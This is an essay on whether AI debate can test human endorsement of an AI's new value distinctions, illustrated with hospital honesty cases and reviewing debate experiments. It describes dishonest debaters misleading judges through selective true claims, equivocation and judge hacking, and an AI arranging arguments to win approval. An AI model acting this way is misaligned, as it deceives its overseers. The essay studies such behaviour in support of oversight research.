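# AI debate as a test of whether humans should endorse an AI's value distinction

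## Value distinctions, endorsement and persuasion

In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems when the flaws in an answer may be too subtle for a human to detect. Debate might also help with questions about values. An AI that has learned a word such as "dishonest" from human examples may draw finer distinctions than the people who supplied the examples. Those people then have to decide whether to adopt the AI's distinction. One proposal is to have a second AI argue against the distinction, and to count people's approval only if they still approve after hearing its argument.

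An AI makes a *value distinction* when it separates cases that its overseers had put under one evaluative word. The distinction is a *conceptual refinement* if people would be right to adopt it and a *conceptual error* if they would be wrong to. Human moral vocabulary has grown through such refinements. Courts, for example, separate murder from manslaughter, though both are killings. Overseers therefore have no reason to reject every new distinction on sight, but they need a way to tell refinements from errors.

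### Two distinctions in a hospital

Two constructed examples show the difficulty. In the first, a hospital runs an AI assistant that answers patients' questions. Before the launch, a panel of doctors and nurses marked sample exchanges as honest or dishonest. It marked every exchange that withheld a prognosis from the patient as dishonest. An AI trained on those labels later proposes splitting the exchanges that withheld a prognosis into separate classes.

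*Distinction A* separates withholding information at the patient's earlier request from withholding it on the doctor's decision. One patient tells her oncologist before a scan that she does not want to hear survival estimates unless she asks, and the oncologist notes this in her record. When the scan is bad, the assistant answers her questions about nausea and appointment times and does not volunteer the estimate. A second patient has made no such request, but his doctor thinks he would lose heart and tells the assistant to withhold the estimate. The panel marked both exchanges dishonest, but under Distinction A only the second is dishonest.

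*Distinction B* treats misleading someone with selected true statements as honest. A third patient asks whether her treatment is working. The assistant truthfully replies that the main tumour has shrunk by a fifth and that her blood counts are the best since spring, but leaves out that the same scan showed new growths on her liver. She then tells her family that she is recovering. The panel marked this exchange dishonest too, but B counts it as honest because it contains no false statement.

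A looks like a refinement, because the first patient has decided what she wants to know and nobody has given her a false belief. B looks like an error, because the reply leaves the third patient believing something false about what she asked. Both verdicts can be disputed. The first patient may have changed her mind since the scan, and distinctions like B are accepted elsewhere. American perjury law, for instance, covers false statements but generally excludes true ones that mislead. Still, a test that failed A and passed B would be hard to trust on more difficult cases.

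### Why labels and persuasion cannot decide

Agreement with the panel's existing labels, the obvious standard, does not distinguish A from B. Suppose the panel marked 200 exchanges that hid a prognosis, of which 30 followed a patient's request, 30 misled with true statements, and 140 did neither. An AI that applies A would disagree with the panel on 30 exchanges, and so would an AI that applies B, so both would score 85 per cent. With a different mix of patients, one would score higher, but only because of which patients were in the hospital that year. This standard also counts every departure from the labels as a mistake, so no refinement of them could pass.

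The panel could sensibly look at the disputed exchanges again with the patient's request in view. Its second opinion would then replace the labels as the standard, so someone has to say under what conditions a second opinion deserves more weight than the first.

Suppose the only condition is that the AI explains its distinction and the panel agrees. The AI could easily write a persuasive case for B. It could argue that patients draw their own conclusions, that no clinician can control every inference, and that every conversation leaves something out. It could add that auditors can check a transcript for false statements but would have to guess at intentions to enforce a rule against misleading people. These claims are all true or nearly true, but the AI has selected and arranged them for effect. B permits exactly this, so an AI that applies B would classify its own one-sided advocacy as honest.

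One check is to have the same AI argue for the contrary distinction before a similar panel. If each panel approves the distinction it hears defended, their approval is not evidence of either distinction's merits. But this check detects only persuasion that works regardless of content. The argument about auditors is persuasive for rules like B but not for most others, and it may still mislead the panel. Asking the panel afterwards whether the AI persuaded them fairly doesn't help much either, because people who have come to accept B will tend to remember the AI's case as what cleared up their confusion.

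Discounting everything an AI argues would be no better, because A would go out along with B.

### Accounts of reflective endorsement

*Reflective endorsement* is approval that a person would keep after learning the relevant facts, the best objections, and how the approval came about. Because this approval is hypothetical, nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can only approximate those conditions in a test and see what people then think. Philosophers have described the conditions in several ways.

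John Rawls's version is reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her *considered judgments*, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other until they agree. In *narrow* equilibrium, she only makes small corrections to her initial judgments. In *wide* equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and she may revise any judgment.

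Whether a panel would accept A depends on whether it seeks a narrow or a wide equilibrium. A panel seeking a narrow one would settle on a principle that fits its labels, perhaps "always tell the patient", and reject A. A panel seeking a wide one might recall that it sees nothing dishonest in a clinic not telling a man whether he carries the gene for Huntington's disease when he has said he does not want to know. That judgment conflicts with the labels, and a principle that accounted for both the clinic and the overruling doctor would look a lot like A. B has the opposite problem. A panel that accepted B would also have to call a drug salesman honest when he mentions only the trials that went well.

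Philosophers disagree about how much weight the starting judgments keep. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows a person to adopt an entirely new outlook. On both views later reflection can override the starting judgments, so the panel's labels are at most evidence. Rawls would drop judgments that people make with hesitation, but Joseph Raz objected that lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment. Raz's advice seems better here, because a nurse who hesitated before marking the first patient's exchange dishonest may have half noticed what A makes explicit.

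Norman Daniels added a safeguard against circular support, the *independence constraint*. A background theory strengthens a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle. Suppose the AI defends B with a theory that people alone are responsible for the inferences they draw. If its only evidence for the theory is that replies like the one about the tumour seem acceptable, the theory gives B no support beyond what those judgments already give it.

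Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium because a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be fiction, and he saw no reason to suppose that a person's confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. Defenders such as T. M. Scanlon answer that the justification comes from examining and modifying the judgments, not from the confidence a person started with. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt considered the desires that survive this process rational.

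Theories in this family, often called ideal-advisor theories, tie what is good for someone to what an improved version of that person would want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith explicitly framed the idea as advice, arguing that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. This framing helps with A because a fully informed version of the first patient already knows her prognosis, so it makes little sense to ask whether that version wants to hear it. We can still ask whether the informed version would want the less informed patient to be told.

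A person may also approve of a view because somebody manipulated her into it, a problem that philosophers of autonomy have studied. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the standard difficulty with this account. If manipulation shaped the desire, it may have shaped the higher-level approval too, and appealing to a still higher level starts a regress. John Christman looked instead at how the desire developed. In his formulation, as quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (online 2020), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) treats this historical component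 as a crucial advance on Frankfurt and describes it as covering beliefs as well as desires. So it also makes sense to ask whether the panel would keep a view about honesty after learning how it came to hold that view.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman takes up the worry that accounts like his own appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The hospital panel is better placed than most people in one respect, because the AI's part in the history can be on file, including the drafts it wrote, the examples it dropped and the reward its developers trained it on. That file would not cover the panel's own part, such as fatigue or a wish to please the hospital. Appealing to history also may not escape the regress, since the person who reviews the history is the person it produced. Showing the record to colleagues who never heard the AI's case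 would be a partial remedy.

### Four working criteria

All these accounts are too idealised for a hospital to apply directly, but together they suggest four criteria that a test can approximate.

1. *Full relevant information.* The overseers know the facts that bear on the distinction. For A these include when the patient made her request and whether she could withdraw it. For B they include what patients went on to believe after replies of this kind. Somebody has to judge which facts are relevant, and an AI that makes the selection can mislead at this stage without a single false statement.

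2. *The best objections heard.* For A, the best objection is probably that a request from March may not express what the patient wants in June. An overseer can accept this and keep A, with an added duty to check back with her, so an objection may improve a distinction without sinking it. B has no such easy repair. If the assistant chose its words for the false impression they would leave, it did the thing that makes lying objectionable in the first place.

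3. *Stability under changes in presentation.* Approval persists when the order of the cases, the wording or the speaker changes. This criterion needs a separate check because careful thought does not secure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which order and framing swayed the judgments of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Stability proves little by itself, of course. A prejudice can be perfectly stable.

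4. *Survival of disclosure.* Approval persists once the overseers learn how it arose. Suppose they find out that the AI wrote forty versions of its case for B and showed them the one that a model of the panel had rated highest. That does not refute B, since a sound view can have a disreputable origin. It does give them cause to go through the reasons again without the AI's arrangement of them. A first recoil should not settle the matter either, because some overseers would drop A merely on hearing that a machine had thought of it.

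The criteria don't specify whose endorsement counts. Doctors and nurses have a stake in B, which would make some of their worst conversations easier, and Rawls's conditions on considered judgments exclude people who stand to gain from the answer. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit faced a similar problem when studying social disadvantage. They interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory based on what they heard. A hospital that wanted to know whether A is a refinement would have good reason to ask patients.

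### Path dependence

The main objection to any standard of this kind is that reflection may have no single endpoint. Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles she settles on.

Suppose two nurses on the panel start with different cases. The first starts with patients who begged not to hear a number and were told it anyway. She comes to think of honesty as respect for what a person has asked to know, so A seems obvious to her. The second starts with a hospital that hid its own surgical errors. She concludes that clinicians always find a reason for silence, and she sees A as another such reason. The two nurses still disagree after both have read every file and heard every argument.

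More information might not resolve the nurses' disagreement, because they differ over how much candour weighs against a patient's wishes, and correcting mistakes about what happened to whom does not settle that. They also can't easily agree on a better way to reflect, because choosing a method involves value judgments. For example, asking them to reflect calmly could exclude anger at a colleague who hid a prognosis, and that anger may be what allows a nurse to see that hiding it was wrong. Letting each nurse use the method she already favours shields that preference from criticism, and she may be ambivalent about it anyway. Letting her use the method she would favour after ideal reflection is circular. Approval in hindsight is too easy to obtain, since a panel that an AI has talked into B may well recommend the same process to others.

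Some philosophers reply that moral views will converge. Smith holds that fully rational agents would agree about what there is reason to do, and he points to past moral disputes that argument has settled, which is encouraging but far from proof. Scanlon suggests tracing a disagreement back to the step where it began and asking which choice looks better on review. If both hold up, he considers both views justified, and he regards this as pluralism, not relativism. Others suggest changing a person's views in small steps, each of which the person approves in advance. This prevents sudden conversions, but a long series of acceptable steps can still lead to views that nobody would have agreed to adopt at the start.

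One can also accept some indeterminacy. Some people are clearly tall even though "tall" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, paths of reflection that reach different answers on hard questions may agree on easier ones. If overseers who begin from candour, from patients' wishes and from patients' welfare all end up rejecting B, their disagreement about how long a request stays valid is no reason to accept it. A more radical reply is to drop the assumption that reflection uncovers an existing answer. The better-informed selves are then only advisers, and the actual person still has to choose whose advice to follow. On this view, a hospital that adopts A would be partly deciding what honesty means on its wards.

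Tolerance of indeterminacy is probably the most useful of these for a test of endorsement, because it allows a verdict on B even if some other questions have none. Path dependence is most harmful when the AI seeking approval also controls the order of the files, since it could start the whole panel on those that suit its case. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when it holds across several orders that the AI did not choose.

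### Mill on opposition

Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, thought people could rely on the results of discussion before it ended. He argued in chapter 2 that human judgment is fallible and deserves trust only because discussion and experience can correct it, so people may rely on an opinion only while they keep the means of correcting it at hand. They have the right to act on an opinion if they presume it true because every opportunity to refute it has failed, but not if they assume it true in order to stop anyone from trying. The best-warranted beliefs, he wrote, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Even the Catholic Church, he noted, hears a devil's advocate before it canonises a saint.

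Mill thought opposition mattered most in subjects like morals. In geometry all the argument is on one side, but in morals and politics he reckoned that three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of dispelling the appearances that favour some other opinion. A person who knows only the case for one opinion therefore has no ground for preferring it. Mill also thought people must hear objections from those who believe them and do their utmost to defend them, not just from a teacher who states the objections and then refutes them. An AI that lists the objections to its own distinction and answers each in turn is in the position of that teacher.

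A new value distinction may have no sincere opponents, because nobody has had time to become one. Mill argued that where opponents do not exist, people must imagine them and supply the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could devise. He wanted teachers to find "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a learner as hard as an eager adversary would. He thought Socratic dialogue had once done this, and that it had been done less well by the disputations of the medieval schools, which he faulted for taking their premises from authority. A panel that used its own old labels as premises when arguing about A and B would repeat this fault.

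Mill wrote that people are still "far enough from certainty" even when a challenge to their opinion fails. They have come as close to it as the present state of human reason allows, and only if the contest stays open to anyone who later finds a better objection. A single hearing before one hospital panel gives much less assurance. The second AI in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed would be a contrivance of the kind Mill described, an opponent with a strong incentive to win, though it need not believe what it argues.

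## How AI debate works and why it might make endorsement trustworthy

### The protocol

In the simplest debate that Irving and colleagues describe, two AIs receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the AI that said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and developers train each debater to win.

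The two debaters are normally copies of one model, which is trained by debating itself, much as game-playing programs learn Go. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate, on the theory that it has learned to give answers it could defend. A hospital testing a value distinction still needs the debate, because it wants to know what its panel thinks after hearing one.

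The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, a debater does best by choosing the better answer and defending it truthfully, since its opponent can win by refuting any false claim. The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a bad one, and both may choose the same answer. Researchers measuring judges' performance usually assign the sides instead, with the *honest debater* defending the better answer and the *dishonest debater* defending the worse one.

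Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument, each picking the reply most likely to win, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. If both are strong, the judge can treat the short exchange as evidence about all the arguments they left out, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

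This inference fails if the losing debater argued badly. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, argued in an interview with Daniel Filan that a transcript supports the winning answer only if the other side raised the relevant criticisms.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Many answers rest on more reasoning than a judge can read. Debaters can handle this by breaking an answer into parts, arguing only about the part they disagree on, and then breaking that part up again. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a small example in *Writeup*. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. To support the total, it has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent disputes the claim that there are five primes up to 10. The dishonest debater then splits that range too and claims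 that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge now has to check only five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

Each round halves the range, so the debaters need only forty rounds to get from a trillion numbers to one. The judge could never count the primes among a trillion numbers, but she can check the additions and test the one number left.

Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in *polynomial time*, that is, within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI supplies an answer for the program to check, it can also handle the questions in NP. In a debate with two statements,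 the first AI wins if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

where *q* is the question, *x* and *y* are the two statements, and *H* is the program's verdict. In words, the first AI has some statement that wins whatever the second AI replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and counting the primes in an enormous range.

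The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy, and both assumptions fail in practice. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the wrong step, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Real judges also have prejudices and get tired.

Disputes about values differ from the prime-number example in two further ways. First, they have no equivalent of testing whether 7 is prime. A debate about honesty will most likely narrow to a particular case, and the judge will have to say whether she would call it honest. Her answer is what Rawls calls a considered judgment, which she may later revise. Second, the narrowing relies on knowing how to combine the parts. The prime counts for two halves of a range add up to the total, but nobody has a rule for adding a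 patient's wishes to a duty of candour. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the procedure works when considerations combine in more complicated ways than addition.

### Repairs after trials with people

In 2019 Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. Debaters who understood physics argued about puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, before judges who knew much less physics. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, but unstructured debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation.

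The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and then objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

The judge can't choose well which objection to pursue because she doesn't know where the mistake is. A later version of the rules lets a debater choose by giving up a small part of its score. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater that knows where the opponent's mistake is can do this several times and win the points back at the end. If there is no mistake to find, the debater loses those points.

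Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list further repairs, and three of them matter especially for disputes about value words.

Judges had trouble deciding whether some claims were true, so the team asked which of two answers was better. A standard example of such a claim is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king. Asking which answer is better helps with a word like "honest", because the panel can compare B with its old label even if it doubts there is any fact about which of them is true. But an answer can be better in ways that have nothing to do with honesty. Barnes told Filan that the question soon brings in the judge's own ethics. She recalled a student debate in which one team argued that a vote for its answer would make debating more fun, which would benefit students. A defender of B could similarly argue that B makes transcripts easy to audit. That is a reason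 to use B in audits, but it doesn't show that misleading a patient is honest. The hospital would have to tell the debaters what the classification is for.

*Meta-debate.* A dishonest debater can make several claims that are each true but misleading together. An opponent who can only challenge individual claims then has no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in it. The opponent can use that question to explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. Any debate about B needs this rule, because without it only false claims could count against a debater, and B judges the hospital's assistant in the same way.

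A debater can also win by using one word with two meanings. In the physics trials, one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with the air inside it. The first step of its argument was true only under one meaning, and the second step only under the other. Cross-examination addresses this by saving a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant and show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent has attacked since, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.

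In the prime-number example, the opponent has something to attack whether or not "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the claim of two primes is false. If it does, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes, such as putting the question to a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Value words make such shifts easy. B's defender might use "honest" to mean "containing no false statement" when arguing that the reply about the tumour is honest, then use it to mean "safe to rely on" when arguing that the assistant may give honest replies. Each step is plausible under the meaning it uses, and a tired judge could accept both.

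### A debate over Distinction B

Suppose the hospital asks two AIs whether B or the old label better classifies the reply about the tumour, and explains that the label should tell people which replies they can trust. The AI defending B points out that the reply contained no false statement and makes the same case as before about omissions and auditors. Its opponent doesn't dispute these claims, but uses the meta-debate to argue that, even if true, they don't support B.

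The opponent then describes a case. A nurse starting her shift asks the assistant whether a patient has had his evening dose of blood thinner. The assistant replies that the doctor ordered it at eight and the pharmacy delivered it at nine, but leaves out that the patient refused to take it. The nurse moves on to the next bed, and by morning the patient has a clot. B counts the assistant's reply as honest because everything it said was true.

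This case is well chosen because the judges are doctors and nurses. B might make their conversations with patients easier, but here one of them is the person misled. B's defender can't easily say that people are responsible for their own conclusions, since the nurse drew the only conclusion that the reply invited. The opponent could also ask a saved copy of the defender whether people can rely on replies that are honest in B's sense. If the copy says yes, the nurse's case refutes it, and if it says no, B doesn't do what the hospital wanted from the label.

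B's defender could still reply by restricting B to conversations with patients, but then it would have to explain why patients deserve less than nurses. A better reply would be that the assistant was negligent towards the nurse, not dishonest, because it failed in a duty to report. The opponent could answer that a negligent assistant would have overlooked the refusal, while this one chose its words to avoid mentioning it. The two AIs would then disagree only about whether choosing words in that way is dishonest. The panel can answer that without training in philosophy, but a member who had fully accepted B could still side with its defender, because the answer depends on what counts as dishonest.

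A debate over Distinction A would expose a weakness in the 2018 rules. A's defender could address the objection about outdated requests by adding a duty to check back with the patient. But Irving and colleagues say that a debater who switches to a different answer should lose. In the holiday example, the AI that proposed Alaska can't win by changing its answer to Hawaii. A hospital that applied this rule strictly might reject A over a fault that is easy to fix. It would do better to let the defender amend the distinction and hold a new debate on the amended version.

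### Debate and consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* as a comparison for debate, to show what an opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random, so the expert defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge questions the expert and decides when to stop. The expert may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument per round in both conditions.

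Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell true answers from plausible ones, the model learns to sound plausible. A consultant with the wrong answer deliberately tries to sound plausible. An actual model may be right much more than half the time, so consultancy probably exaggerates the danger.

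When the hospital panel hears an AI explain B and then asks it questions, the format is called consultancy. Any objections have to come from the panel, and if nobody on it thinks of a case like the nurse's, the AI has no reason to mention one.

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side answers the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a design called double consultancy, which separates the effects of these two differences. One consultant argues for each answer, neither replies to the other, and the judge reads both cases together. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the refutations must be helping. In the hospital example, the panel would learn from two separate cases that there is something to say against B, but it would see an answer to the point about auditors only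 if the second consultant happened to anticipate that point.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for using debate as a test of endorsement has four premises, and the first three concern a distinction that is a conceptual error.

1. The opponent can find a flaw in the distinction.
2. The opponent will state the flaw.
3. The judge will recognise the flaw when the opponent states it.
4. If the judge approves of a distinction after a debate of this kind, her verdict is a reflective endorsement.

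The conclusion is that overseers can trust their approval of a distinction that has survived debate, and may adopt the distinction.

The first three premises only have to hold most of the time for the test to be useful, but small failures add up. Suppose an AI proposes 50 errors and 50 refinements, and the opponent finds a flaw in 90 per cent of the errors, states 90 per cent of the flaws it finds, and gets the judge to recognise 90 per cent of those it states. About 36 errors then fail and 14 survive. The first three premises don't cover refinements, so a judge who rejected every distinction would satisfy them perfectly. If 40 of the 50 refinements survive, about a quarter of all surviving distinctions are errors. Experimenters therefore need to measure how often refinements are rejected as well as how often errors survive.

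Whether opponents can find flaws is probably the easiest of these to test. Experimenters can write distinctions with known flaws, count how many the opponent finds, and then repeat the test with longer supporting arguments. The opponent should be as capable as the AI it argues against, because a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways that a weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same network for both, which equalises their ability but also gives them the same blind spots. If the network learned "dishonest" from labelled examples that never included a misled nurse, both copies may miss that case.

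The zero-sum reward is the main reason to expect an opponent to state the flaws it finds. But the reward is for winning, so an opponent that knows the real flaw in B may raise a worse objection instead if the panel will like it more. To check for this, experimenters could compare the objections a model raises in debates with those it lists when asked separately. Irving and colleagues worried that, during training, two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to one that starts lying again. They also proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

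To test whether judges recognise flaws, researchers need questions with an *answer key*, an independently known correct answer they can use to score the verdicts. They also need to know what the judges believed beforehand. Irving and colleagues pointed to belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits their existing beliefs instead of by its logic. Debaters may learn to exploit such biases to win, which is called *judge hacking*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their opinions first and arranged for about half of them to start out wrong. With this design, researchers can see when a debate misleads people as well as when it corrects them.

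*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify whatever qualities the judge already has. It would improve the verdicts of a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, but worsen those of a judge who welcomes arguments for her bias. If so, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. The paper calls this threshold only an intuition and leaves open whether people are above it.

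The same paper offers some support for the premise about reflective endorsement. It suggests defining alignment by the answers people would give in reflective equilibrium, which it takes to include unlimited knowledge and time to think, and presents debate as a way to approximate this. However, debate directly meets only one of the four working criteria for endorsement, which is that people hear objections. Facts come up if they help one side win. The protocol has no steps for changing the order of the cases or showing the judge how the AIs arrived at their arguments. Researchers could add both steps, and ask the judges again some weeks later whether they still approve.

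Barnes also told Filan that a judge may see that an answer has won without understanding why it is right, because she has to assume that the claims nobody challenged were correct. This seems acceptable for a physics puzzle, where people only want the answer. It is less clear that a nurse endorses a view of honesty if she approves of it partly because an AI raised no further objections.

Irving and colleagues expected moral questions to be a harder test than the informal game they had played, in which debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They conceded that someone could believe debate works for that game and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may refuse to give up a mistaken moral sentiment. They therefore proposed future experiments on moral questions with biased judges. They thought researchers could start without waiting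 for better AI, possibly with questions about fairness.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed one such experiment, based on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers. Employers responded to otherwise identical résumés at different rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. In the debate version, judges would hear a few steps of argument before deciding whether to call a candidate back. Nobody knows which candidates deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so the experimenters would know part of the right answer. Later work has applied debate to subjective questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), for example, tested it on 145 scenarios, but the judge was told to stay objective and was assigned no beliefs, so the experiments didn't test whether debate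 can change the mind of a judge who starts out biased.

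## Experiments in which debate made judges more accurate

Debate made judges more accurate in several experiments that used questions with an answer key. How much it helped depended heavily on what the judge could see and on what the researchers compared debate with.

### Early results and the hidden text

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that giving people a short debate did not help them answer the hard questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, 2022). In a follow-up, two-turn debates also did not help.

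In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The judges could not read the story and saw only the lines that the debaters chose to quote. The researchers attributed the improvement over earlier results to their format, in which debates ran longer, followed looser rules and let the judge take part.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters in that experiment with language models and again hid the story from the judges. Model judges reached 76 per cent accuracy and human judges 88 per cent, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat, though. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the model judge agreed with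 the strongest consultants over 90 per cent of the time. Such a judge is right only about half the time, because half the consultants defend wrong answers.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as stories. They found similar gains for the stories. On the other tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

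In the story tasks, unlike the others, the debaters can read something the judge can't, which researchers call *information asymmetry*. This imitates an expert whom the judge can't check, while the experimenters, who have the story, still know the right answers. But a debater can help just by finding and quoting the right passage, and the gains shrink when the judge can read the story too, so part of the gain comes from the debaters searching the text for the judge.

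The hospital panel has little use for a search tool when it considers Distinction B. It already knows that the scan showed new growths on the patient's liver and that the assistant left them out, so an opponent who quoted the scan report would tell it nothing new. A search tool would be more useful for facts that an AI might have on file and the panel might not, such as what patients believed after receiving similar replies.

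### What the opponent contributes

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also used the hidden stories, but with stricter comparisons. The researchers trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to win debates before a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. They had tuned the judge on human verdicts so that it no longer agreed with whoever was speaking. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but it did not rise when the researchers trained consultants in the same way.

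The researchers also measured how much of debate's advantage they could reproduce without any exchange between the two sides. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a single consultant and 77 per cent with full debate. Accuracy was 72 per cent when the judge scored a case for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the results, and 75 per cent when the judge saw both cases at once, an arrangement called double consultancy.

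So most of the nine-point lead over ordinary consultancy came from hearing a case for each answer and comparing them. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, where the debaters could not reply to each other, as after two-turn debates. The same study concludes that either the debaters were not really refuting each other or their refutations did not help the judge. This fits poorly with the original argument that the better answer wins because an opponent can refute a lie. Debate may instead raise accuracy simply because good answers usually have better evidence.

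Training seemed to teach the debaters useful habits. By the end they quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' arguments that persuaded the trained judge also tended to persuade a different, untrained model, which was much less true of the consultants' arguments.

### Judges with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who already had opinions on the topic, unlike judges with no stake in the answer to a question about a story they have not read. From a pool of 650 people, the researchers selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. These participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses". Experts had checked each of the 121 claims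 against scientific papers.

In each session, a participant said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played every AI role and had reference sources to cite. Participants could ask questions along the way. The researchers kept 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about the same amount, raising accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent among mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent among sceptical judges.

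The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy at the end of the experiment. They don't show that debate itself helped mainstream judges more. The leads differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by more than seven points and raised that of sceptics by five. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five), and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate beats consultancy overall, but doesn't settle whether it does so for sceptics.

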